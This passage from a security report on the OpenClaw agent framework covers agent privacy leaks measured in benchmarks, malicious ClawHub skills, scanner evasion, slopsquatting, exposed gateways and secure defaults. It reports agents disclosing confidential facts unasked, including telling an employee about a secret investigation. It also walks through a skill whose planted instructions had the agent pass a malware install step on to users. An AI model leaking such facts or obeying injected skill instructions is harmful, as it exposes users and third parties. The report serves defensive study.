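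| Protection | What OpenClaw provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A description of how the apps and the extension use each kind of data | The same for the gateway, where the owner has to set the purpose |
| Access limits | Allowlists for senders and separate sessions for groups | Separate sessions for direct messages, unless the owner turns them on; protection from other programs that can read the agent's files |
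| Retention period | Archiving of many inactive conversations after 30 days | A date by which the text disappears |
| Deletion | Commands to reset or delete a conversation | Removal of every copy, since an archived transcript can remain |
| Accountable operator | An email address for privacy questions | A named legal entity |

OpenClaw can reasonably explain some of these gaps. It runs no central cloud service, so it never receives Maria's email and could not delete it. It also advises people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways. But this leaves owners to do most of the work of protecting personal data, and many of them have never had to set a retention period.

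A hosted version can make it clearer who is responsible. Operator.io, which runs OpenClaw for its customers, identifies itself in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) as Operator Research, Inc., a Delaware corporation. Customers know which company to hold accountable, but that company also has the data.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a self-hosted agent, that is usually the person or company that runs it. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, which may cover Maria's use of the agent at home but not her employer's use. A company that connects an agent to its staff's mailboxes needs a legal basis, and a further justification for health data. It must also tell people how it uses their data, collect no more than it needs and keep it no longer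 than necessary.

The company also normally has one month to answer a request for access or deletion. If the brother asked it to erase his email, someone would have to search the transcripts, archives, memory files, logs and backups, and contact the model provider. The company should therefore know where all these copies are before it turns the agent on.

### How often agents disclose private facts without an attack

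In the most recent test, Guo and colleagues filled 11 work and travel applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, with invented data and gave agents 936 tasks. The agents could complete every task without revealing a protected fact, and they were never instructed to reveal one. In one task, a recruiting coordinator wanted to send a manager an update on job candidates. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, included a note from a background check about an applicant's minor criminal offence in 2017.

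The table gives results for the three OpenClaw setups and for the setups with the lowest and highest leak rates.

| Framework and model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
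| OpenClaw, Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

ADK is Google's Agent Development Kit. The model affected leak rates the most, but the framework also affected them. Opus 5 leaked more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, while GPT-6 Astra leaked less often in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own framework.

These rates are better suited to comparing agents than to predicting how often one will leak data in everyday use. The researchers had an AI reword the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a complete summary or the exact wording of a source. They then kept only the tasks in which a trial agent, OpenClaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something.

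Agents leaked facts that look sensitive less often. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A booking can still reveal a great deal, for example if it is for a stay near a cancer clinic. Agents also broke the GDPR's general rules on processing more often than its special rule for data such as health records. An AI model matched the leaks to the laws, so these are not legal findings.

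*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle private information over several days of work. A pilot with OpenClaw found 87 privacy failures in 240 tasks, and in 67 of these the agent had done what the user asked. In one case, a user wanted to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, and the agent told the employee that the company had been secretly investigating them and planned to cancel their logins. An owner who checked only whether the meeting was in the calendar would think the agent had succeeded.

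Their main experiment used 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Without added protection, the best of the six models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks but only 52.9% of whole sequences. If each task carried an independent risk, about 51% of six-task sequences would be free of leaks (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51), which is close to the measured result. A leak rate that seems tolerable for one request therefore becomes a serious problem over a week of use.

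Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in about 10% of these tasks but in 94% of Guo and colleagues' tasks. The main reason is probably that Guo and colleagues selected tasks that had already caused a leak. Staab and colleagues also used a model from the Gemini family to judge the results, which might have favoured Gemini. Nobody can yet give a reliable leak rate for ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues think that leaking is tied to ability, because the models they studied that shared more of the necessary facts also shared more of the private ones. *CI-Work* (2026), an earlier test of workplace agents, found a similar but moderate correlation. Guo and colleagues' newer results count against a fixed trade-off between completing tasks and protecting private data, because Opus 5 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.8 Flash both completed at least 97% of the tasks, but one leaked about a third as often as the other.

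### Reading less

Adding a sentence to the prompt that asks the agent to protect privacy does very little. In Wang and Zhang's tests, it reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 43.0%. Staab and colleagues found that it made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse, and that it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less useful without making it better at protecting privacy.

Keeping private facts out of the context window is safer. Agents tend to read far more than they need. In Wang and Zhang's tasks, 79.2% of the protected facts reached the model. To answer Maria's colleague, the agent needs only a tool that shows when Maria is free. Without access to her email for this task, it could not mention the operation.

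Limiting what the agent reads also limits what it can do. For example, it could not tell that Maria might move a dentist's appointment but not her brother's surgery. Reading less also does not prevent leaks by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash encountered the fewest protected facts of the five models but did not have the lowest leak rate, perhaps because it explored poorly.

### Separate memories for separate people

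OpenClaw recommends a setting that gives each sender on each channel a separate session. Anyone who lets other people message their agent should turn it on. The agent then loses some continuity, since it no longer connects what one person said with what another asked.

Separate sessions still share the agent's memory files, which belong to the whole workspace. A family or office that needs to keep each person's data separate should run a gateway for each person, under different user accounts on the computer, although this means more software to install and update. The owner can test the separation by having the agent save an invented fact to memory from one account, then asking about it from another.

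### Checking messages before they leave

A check on outgoing messages had the best results for its cost. Wang and Zhang's version uses a second model and works in three steps:

1. After the agent reads something, the second model lists the facts in it, with the five elements of contextual integrity for each.
2. Before the agent sends a message, the second model compares the message with this list and judges whether each fact is appropriate for this recipient and purpose.
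3. It lets the fact through, replaces it with something more general, or blocks it.

For Maria's colleague, the second step should catch the operation, and the third could replace it with "a family commitment". The check reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 17.8%, and the average helpfulness score hardly changed.

The leak rate depended on which question the second model was given. When it looked only for personal information about people other than the user, 26.5% of tasks still leaked data. That check would miss Maria's own diagnosis, though it would catch information about her brother. When the model instead checked whether each fact was necessary for the task, the rate fell to 19.7%. The researchers also put the same three questions into the agent's prompt without a separate check, and the rate fell only to about 41%.

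The second model missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agent had read, and it could not assess a fact that was missing from its list. In one case it generalised a message so often that the reply no longer answered anything. If the check itself fails, the message is sent anyway, so the check is not a defence against an attacker. AI judges scored all the results, and the five agents used models that are no longer current. The second model also reads everything the agent reads, so if it runs at another company, that company receives the brother's email too.

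Staab and colleagues move the check earlier. Their system, PrivacyFlow, plans each task before acting and considers what the recipient could infer from facts they already know, since an agent can reveal a secret without stating it. In the OpenClaw pilot, a meeting agenda mentioned "remediation actions", which was enough for a manager to work out that they were under a confidential audit.

PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text. Usefulness fell slightly for that model but by about a fifth for DeepSeek V3.2, often because a plan left out details that the task needed.

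PrivacyFlow can also prompt the user in uncertain cases. With GPT-5.4, it did so in 89.4% of tasks, far too often for a person to consider each question properly. Another model played the user in this experiment and mostly agreed, so the results do not show how well real people would decide.

An owner can test any of these checks with a dummy mailbox that mixes useful facts with invented private ones. The owner then poses as the colleague from a second account and asks ordinary questions. Each question needs to be asked several times, because repeating Guo and colleagues' tasks five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

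### Local models

Running the model on the owner's own machine keeps the brother's email from reaching a model provider. This requires suitable hardware, and models that fit on a home computer are generally weaker.

Switching to a local model doesn't prevent the agent from leaking personal data in its reply to the colleague, and could make such leaks more likely. Sharma and colleagues found that smaller open-weight models often leaked more than larger ones, and the open model Kimi K3 leaked in 88.4% of tasks in OpenClaw, about twice the rate of Opus 5. An owner who switches to a local model should therefore keep the check on outgoing messages and run it locally too.

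### Expiry dates

Deleting every copy of old data prevents it from leaking later. OpenClaw can start a new session daily or after a period of inactivity, but both options are off by default. A new session clears the agent's current context but leaves the old transcript in storage.

For sensitive conversations, OpenClaw offers incognito threads, which it keeps in the computer's working memory and deletes after 24 hours or when the gateway restarts. The agent cannot resume a deleted thread, which is inconvenient for long tasks. The agent's tools can still save files during the conversation, and the model provider still receives the messages.

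An owner who wants personal data to actually expire has to apply the expiry date to transcripts, archives, memory files, logs and backups, and choose a provider whose own retention period is acceptable. To test this, the owner can email the agent an invented fact, ask a question that requires that fact, and search all of these places for it after the date has passed.

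## Vetting the skills and packages an agent loads

A skill adds a stranger's instructions to an agent that may already have access to its owner's email, files and keys. OpenClaw owners find most skills on ClawHub, a public registry that grew from 2,857 skills around the start of February 2026 to 65,175 in June. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there in early 2026 required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

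### Why a skill is riskier than an ordinary plug-in

A scanner can examine the code of an ordinary plug-in, but a skill consists mainly of written instructions, which OpenClaw trusts as if they came from the person who runs the agent. In early 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and that nothing filtered the text before the model read it.

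An attacker who publishes a skill doesn't have to hide instructions in a web page, because the agent's owner installs them with the skill. The instructions can also look like part of the skill's normal work. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, explains that attackers can present reading credentials as login setup, or collecting files as synchronisation.

A skill can do harm without containing a harmful program, because its instructions can have the agent or the user download one from elsewhere. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, points out that many skills have setup steps such as downloading a program or pasting a command, so users have learned to trust such steps.

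### The fake finance skill

One skill on ClawHub, called yahoofinance, offered financial data. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. OpenClaw loaded the skill's instructions. They stated that finance operations required an extra program, whose name made it look like part of OpenClaw.
2. The agent passed this requirement on to the user, with the same authority as anything else it said about its tools.
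3. On Windows, the user had to download an archive and run the program inside. On a Mac, the user had to open a web page and paste a command from it into the terminal.
4. The program or command gave the attacker control of the computer.

The skill had no finance functions at all. Its own files contained nothing executable, so a scan of them had no malware to find.

OpenClaw's allowlist and approval prompts check commands that the agent asks to run. In this case the user ran the command, so neither control applied, and a stricter allowlist would not have helped. A sandbox around the agent would not have helped either, because the malware ran outside it. The framework could have warned the user that the requirement came from an unknown publisher, but it kept no record of which instructions came from the owner and which came from a skill.

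### How many skills are malicious

Around February 1, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that the audit covered all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, and that Yomtov validated every finding. Apparently, 335 of the malicious skills came from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The campaign used the same trick as the finance skill. On February 16, Koi updated its count of malicious skills to 824, after the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

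Other studies used software to select suspicious skills and then checked them by hand. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) selected 2,473 candidates on ClawHub and confirmed 627 after test runs and manual review. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries and confirmed 400 of 620 candidates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers two registries that index skills on GitHub and found 157 malicious skills, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). OpenClaw published its own count in June, based on the verdicts of its automated reviewer.

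| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about February 1 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 7.8% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April 20 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| OpenClaw, June 1 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User*, January | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 | 0.2% |
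| *MalSkills*, by March | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |

The share of known malicious skills on ClawHub fell mainly because the registry grew more than twentyfold while the number of such skills stayed in the hundreds. ClawHub also removed many of them. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 skills from the April snapshot were still identifiable in the registry. The later figures are probably too low, since nobody reviewed the skills the software did not flag.

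A few publishers can also greatly change the total. The security response team Antiy CERT counted at least 1,184 malicious skills by February 5, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Twelve accounts published all of them, and one of those accounts published 677. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one, perhaps because it included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

Many articles say that about 20% of ClawHub was malicious. *SkillGate* (2026) gives this share with the count of 1,184 malicious skills, while *SKILLLITE*, citing Cisco, gives it with "over 800". At 20%, those counts would imply registries of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills. Koi's count of 824 came from a registry of more than 10,700, so 20% is wrong for that count. Bitdefender's figure of 17% covers only the skills it analysed in the first weeks.

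*SkillSieve* (2026) cites audits that found critical security issues in 13.4% of skills and vulnerabilities in 26.1%. These higher percentages don't measure how many skills are malicious, because an honest author can write a vulnerable skill.

### What ClawHub checks now

In February, OpenClaw began sending each new skill to VirusTotal. ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's AI reviewer rated benign and blocked downloads of those it rated malicious. OpenClaw warned at the time that harmful instructions in ordinary language would not trigger a virus signature.

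Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One used the same false requirement as the ClawHavoc skills and had passed. Another had 22 MB of meaningless characters added after its malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes a process that uses two outside scanners, SkillSpector from Nvidia and A.I.G from Tencent. ClawHub's own reviewer, ClawScan, then checks whether a skill's instructions, files and permissions fit its stated purpose. Users see a status, such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level based on how much power the skill has. ClawHub also accepts user reports, hides suspect listings and bans publishers.

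An earlier version of the same page also listed VirusTotal, but the current one does not. If ClawHub has stopped using it, its screening could be significantly weaker. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious in OpenClaw's June data, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But ClawScan received both scanners' results before reaching its verdicts, so these numbers are not an independent test of either scanner.

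Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, provide a more independent one. Two people with security experience judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The researchers then estimated how many of the skills that deserved human review each scanner had flagged:

| Scanner | Skills of concern that it flagged |
|---|---|
| AI-based scanner | 61.1% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% |
| Static analysis (examines code without running it) | 21.7% |

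An estimated 24.2% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still deserved review. The reviewers also counted privacy and financial concerns, so these skills were not necessarily malicious. The estimates cover 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole registry or for ClawHub's current scanners.

### What a scan or a signature proves

A clean scan means that the scanning tools used found nothing serious in the submitted files at that time. It doesn't cover instructions that the skill fetches later. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that linked to further instructions. After the skill passed every check, the firm replaced the text behind the link. The skill's own files never had to change, so scanning them again would not have revealed the attack.

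A valid digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer is honest or that the file is safe to run alongside the files it is packaged with. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described fake coding skills that included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded the attacker's code from the same folder. One of these skills was still listed on another registry, skills.sh, as having passed three security audits.

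OpenClaw now has a command that checks an installed skill's version against the registry. When ClawHub itself has established the source, OpenClaw also shows a link to the exact revision of the code. It does not present a link as verified if the publisher merely declared it. The check helps a reviewer find the right code, which they still have to read.

### Packages that do not exist

A related risk is that AI models sometimes suggest installing packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it, and the next developer or coding agent to follow the same suggestion will install the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

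The often-quoted figure that about 20% of package references in AI-generated code are invented comes from a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. The figure doesn't apply to commercial models, for which the average was 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, which is within the range of the commercial models. The test did not include the newest models or agents that look up packages before naming them, and both could well do better.

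All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering one of them. Churilov estimates that a search for such names would cost about $1,160 in model fees. Registering the names is free, but attackers don't seem to be doing it on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months. At least one contained malware, and researchers may have reserved some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

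Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. It is safer to let coding agents install only approved packages at fixed versions. Before approving a package, a person should find its exact name in the official documentation of the software it belongs to, then check its publisher, age and source code. This slows development a little whenever an agent needs a package that has not been approved.

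### A procedure for vetting a skill

The owner should complete these steps before a skill gets access to real data:

1. **Read every file.** Reject the skill if it asks for an unexplained program or a pasted command, hides actions from the user, or rewrites the agent's own instructions. Links to further instructions need the same review. Scripts need a full reading too, since two of the skills that Koi found had a backdoor around line 180 of otherwise working code.
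2. **Check the publisher.** Start from the website of the product or developer and follow its link to the skill. A familiar name is not enough. In June, Manifold Security found 23 ClawHub listings that used OpenClaw's or ClawHub's name without belonging to either, according to an automatically generated brief in DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. There was no evidence of malicious code in them, and ClawHub removed them. Popularity is a poor guide as well, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts and ratings, and Xiong and Zhang found that 77.9% of skills had no stars or comments at all.
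3. **Pin the version.** Pinning keeps the reviewed version in place, and OpenClaw then skips the skill during updates. It doesn't fix the content of web pages that the skill reads. If the skill depends on outside instructions, copy the reviewed text into a local version and remove the link.
4. **Run it without credentials.** Use a sandbox with invented files and fake keys, and try every function, because the backdoor that Koi found ran during an ordinary search. Record which addresses the skill contacts and compare them with its documentation, as Unit 42 recommends. A clean run is not proof of safety, since malicious code can wait for a certain date or a real account.
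5. **Look for what the skill left behind.** Check the agent's memory, settings and scheduled jobs after the test. Unit 42 describes skills whose scheduled jobs kept running after the owner had removed the skill, so restoring the sandbox to its earlier state is safer than uninstalling.
6. **Review each update as new code.** Compare it with the approved version and repeat the test. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and only later added code that stole credentials. A pinned skill also misses security repairs, so the owner needs to check regularly for new versions.

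Vetting is a lot of work for a skill that may contain only a page of instructions. For a simple task, owners can often write that page themselves instead of using a stranger's.

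## Setting safe defaults, releasing and patching

Few owners will vet every skill or test every limit, so many will run a framework with its default settings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three obstacles for these users: they are unaware of the risk, they can't tell from the documentation how to address it, and they lack the skills to make the change. A framework that is secure by default avoids these obstacles because it is safe when installed and users must act deliberately to weaken it.

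Default settings affect how many OpenClaw gateways strangers can reach, which scanning companies can count from outside.

### How many gateways the internet could reach

Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, published on February 9, reports 40,214. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), published on February 12, reports more than 135,000, also from SecurityScorecard. For *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, CyberDesserts (2026) searched Censys's data on March 31 and found 63,070.

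| Date in 2026 | Count | Scanning company | What the search matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control" |
| February 9 | 24,034 | SecurityScorecard | Page titles |
| February 9 | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | The project's browser icons |
| February 12 | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Not stated in the news report |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys | Services that Censys identified as OpenClaw on four ports |

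Much of the variation in the counts comes from the search methods. Censys's January search left out pages with the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted two days earlier. SecurityScorecard presents the rise in its count from 24,034 to 40,214 within a day as growth, but it had also switched from searching by page title to searching by icon.

The companies also counted different things. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard has since updated only some of the numbers in its article, which now gives 42,900 addresses beside the old count of 40,214 installations, so percentages calculated from those two figures would be unreliable.

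CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, but it compares counts from two different companies. Censys's counts nearly tripled between January and March, though it used a different search each time, so it is unclear whether exposure rose or fell.

*ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of more than 500,000 installations in late March, about eight times the Censys count of 63,070 for the same period. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* takes its figure of 250,586 from a public list. Neither explains the counting method. The Censys count is the latest one here with a published search, and it is now eight months old.

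Censys found that most of the publicly reachable gateways it saw still required a token, although a token does not protect against a flaw that bypasses the login. Zheng and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that found hundreds of management pages leaking complete settings files, including keys. That is far fewer than the number of gateways Censys saw.

### What the default network setting was

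SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's default setting, which it says was to listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network the computer is connected to. Nine days earlier, Censys had described the default as local, meaning that only programs on the same computer could connect.

Each description fits some installations. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked the code of OpenClaw version 2026.2.6-3 and found one default for ordinary installations and another for Docker. The analysis favors OpenClaw throughout, but it cites the relevant lines of code, and OpenClaw's documentation describes the same difference.

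| Period | Ordinary installation | Docker | Rule for connections from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 26, 2026 | Probably local only | Unclear | The gateway refused to start only if the login was set to "none" |
| Early February 2026 | Local only | Local network | The gateway refuses to start without a token or password |
| Current documentation | Local only | Every network the container is connected to | The gateway refuses to start without a login method |

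The Docker default is meant to let a browser on the owner's computer open the management page, according to OpenClaw's *Networking and storage*. A local-only setting would prevent this, because "local" inside a container means the container itself. Whether the internet can reach the gateway depends on how the owner publishes the container's port and on the firewall. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that traffic to a published Docker port takes a different route from other incoming traffic, so an owner who blocks the port with ordinary firewall rules may still be exposed. Docker also allows the owner to publish the port only to the computer's own local address, which would be safer and keep the browser working.

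The exposed gateways probably came from Docker, cloud installations and owners who changed the setting, but nobody has measured how many came from each. SecurityScorecard found the gateways concentrated at a few large hosting companies and inferred that people were reusing insecure templates.

Anyone who publishes a template or guide sets defaults for the people who copy it. The *Quick start* from E2B, which hosts agents in isolated cloud machines, opens the gateway to the network, turns off approval of new devices, and supplies an example token if the user has not set one. OpenClaw has since made the device-approval setting ineffective. A guide by Remote OpenClaw says that 0.0.0.0 is the default and advises readers to keep it.

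### A secure-by-default specification

The specification below has eight defaults. A developer should run the tests on a fresh installation, before changing any settings, and repeat them for every installation method the project supports.

| Default | Reason | Cost in convenience | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local connections only | Strangers can't attack a service they can't reach | Using the agent from elsewhere takes a private network or an encrypted tunnel | Connect from another computer nearby and from the internet. Both attempts must fail. |
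| Login required, even locally | Other programs on the computer can reach local services | Each device needs a token or an approval | Request every route without a credential, then try to start the gateway with a blank one |
| Sandbox on | It limits the damage a misled agent can do | The owner must share each folder the agent needs | Use a tool to read a dummy file outside the shared folders |
| No keys stored in plain text | Malware and backups copy files | The owner may have to unlock a key store after each restart | Enter a fake key during setup, then search the disk, logs and backups for it |
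| No unsigned skills | A signature reveals changes made after the publisher signed | New authors need signing keys, and experiments need an exception | Change one character in a signed skill. The framework must refuse it. |
| Outgoing network closed | Stolen data has no way out | The owner must approve each new service | Contact an unlisted server that the tester owns. Its log must stay empty. |
| Logs kept where the agent can't change them | The owner can reconstruct an incident | Logs take up space and hold another copy of private data | Carry out an action, then try to delete its record with the agent's tools |
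| A visible act needed to loosen any of these | An injected instruction or a copied template could otherwise do it unnoticed | Extra steps and lasting warnings | Try each change through the agent, which must fail, and then as the owner, which must leave a warning after a restart |

The last default protects the other seven. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, lists changing an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations. The login test has to cover every route because one forgotten route is enough to bypass it. According to Vulners' *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth*, a gateway with its login turned on still gave out some of the management page's settings to users who had not logged in.

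### OpenClaw's current defaults

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as "conservative". The comparison below also draws on OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, *Configuration* and *Secrets, storage, and logs*.

| Default | Met? | OpenClaw's current setting |
|---|---|---|
| Local connections only | Partly | Yes on ordinary computers, no in containers |
| Login required | Yes | Setup creates a token even for local use, and the gateway rejects blank tokens and published examples |
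| Sandbox on | No | Off, and commands run on the owner's computer without an approval prompt |
| No keys in plain text | No | The settings file may contain tokens; file permissions protect it, and OpenClaw recommends encrypting the disk |
| No unsigned skills | No | OpenClaw checked no signatures in early 2026; an optional command now compares a skill with the registry |
| Outgoing network closed | No | Open for commands on the owner's computer, closed inside the sandbox once it is on |
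| Protected logs | Partly | OpenClaw keeps logs and transcripts, but an agent outside the sandbox can reach the files |
| Visible act to loosen | Partly | Many risky switches have names that begin with "dangerously", and a security audit lists several kinds of risky setting that are on |

OpenClaw's description is fair about who can reach the agent, but not about what the agent can do. For example, OpenClaw has blocked direct messages from strangers by default since January's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026). However, it calls running commands without approval "intentional UX" (user experience) for a single trusted owner. According to the February analysis, tools needed human confirmation by default, so either OpenClaw loosened the setting later or the analysis was wrong.

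The sandbox matters most because several other rows depend on it. An agent that can run any command on the owner's computer can also read stored keys, contact any server and alter its own logs. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox would limit all three, because its containers start with no outgoing network and no access to the agent's usual folder.

Plaintext keys need a separate fix. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* recommends storing them in the operating system's key store. NVIDIA (2026) describes a credential broker in NemoClaw that handles the key for the model provider. That key is still stored in a file on the owner's computer, but only the owner's account can read it.

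### The case for permissive defaults

People install an agent to do things for them, and each of the eight defaults makes it do less at first. The strictest example in OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* forbids commands and file tools, leaving the agent with little except messaging. With that configuration, the agent would not have answered Steinberger's voice message in Morocco. A newcomer who started with it might reasonably conclude that the product doesn't work.

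Strict defaults can also backfire. In late February, OpenClaw tightened its rules about which web pages may control the gateway. OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw Docker Startup Failure* (2026) describes Docker installations that then failed to start because their owners had followed older, looser instructions. The first fix that someone with a broken installation finds may be to turn the protection off.

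These are good arguments against a single strict profile that forbids nearly everything, but weaker ones for leaving the sandbox off. An experienced user can loosen a setting in a minute, but a novice who doesn't know the setting exists can't tighten it. An unsandboxed agent can also harm people who never chose the setting, such as those whose messages it can read.

A framework can be fairly closed by default and still be useful. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the services that NemoClaw lets the agent contact from the start, including Anthropic, GitHub, npm and Telegram. The operator has to approve connections to any other address. The list saves new users from most approval prompts, but an attacker could still collect stolen data through an account on GitHub or Telegram. A sensible starting point would be a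 sandbox with one shared folder, a short list of services, and limits on what the agent may send to each.

### Who should do what

In its account of Moltbook, Wiz proposes that AI assistants automatically switch on row-level security when they build Supabase databases. Wiz also wants hosting platforms to scan for exposed credentials and unsafe settings.

The proposal would have prevented the failure at Moltbook in its original form. It also makes mistakes visible. A table with row-level security and no rules returns nothing to visitors, so the developer sees an empty page and has to decide who may read what.

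However, the coding agent will probably fix that empty page itself, and the quickest fix is a rule that lets everyone read everything. Deng and colleagues found many flaws caused by bug fixes of this kind. The insecure databases behind Lovable's sites show that switching the feature on doesn't guarantee useful rules. The coding tool should therefore also write a test that tries to access the database as a stranger, and run it before release.

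The database host can enforce the basic rule better, because its setting applies to every coding tool and to code that people write by hand. It could refuse requests that use the publishable key to access a table until that table has row-level security. This would break some existing sites, so the host might have to begin with new projects. The host still can't tell which customers should see which rows.

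| Who | Should be responsible for | Depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Database host | Keeping new tables closed until someone writes rules | Who may see each row |
| Coding tool | Writing the rules and testing them as a stranger | A correct description of the users and their rights |
| Framework author | The eight defaults, safe templates and quick repairs | Which people and accounts the owner trusts |
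| User | Choosing who may message the agent and which accounts it gets, and accepting updates | Nearly all the technical settings |

The user's row is deliberately short, containing only decisions that nobody else can make and that a person without technical training can understand. OpenClaw gives its owners far more to do, since it treats exposing a gateway as the owner's mistake. That is reasonable for an expert who changed the setting, but less so for someone who followed the project's own Docker instructions.

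### Reporting flaws and publishing repairs

A project needs a private address for vulnerability reports before its first release. Wiz had to reach Moltbook's maintainer through a direct message on X, which could easily have gone unread. OpenClaw now has a security email address, asks researchers not to publish before a fix is ready, and offers to credit them. It also lists the kinds of report it closes without action, which saves time for both sides.

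The project then has to keep up with the reports. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 OpenClaw advisories published between January 31 and May 15. Suwansathit and colleagues had counted 470 by mid-April, so the project was still adding more than four a day. For 130 of the 602, the study could not find the change that fixed the flaw, which makes the fix harder for outsiders to check. Maintainers had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub security issues that Akhond and colleagues examined. However, maintainers can close an issue without fixing it, and their study does not report how long repairs took.

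OpenClaw fixed the link flaw CVE-2026-25253 on January 29, and the official record followed on February 1. It is right to release the fix first, but in an open-source project an attacker can read the fix as soon as it is public. The gap was longer for a flaw in the management page's settings. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.22, and GitLab's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) is dated May 4. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so an owner who waited for GitLab's notice would have heard about the flaw roughly 12 days after the fix. A project should publish the advisory with the fixed version or very soon after.

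### How many owners update

A patch protects only the people who install it. About ten days after the January 29 release, which introduced the name OpenClaw, SecurityScorecard checked the titles of 23,505 exposed management pages. Only 22% had the new name. The other 78% were still running versions called Clawdbot or Moltbot, which lacked the patches for three serious flaws. The 22% includes new installations, so the share of existing owners who had updated was probably lower. But the sample covered only exposed gateways, and more careful owners may update faster.

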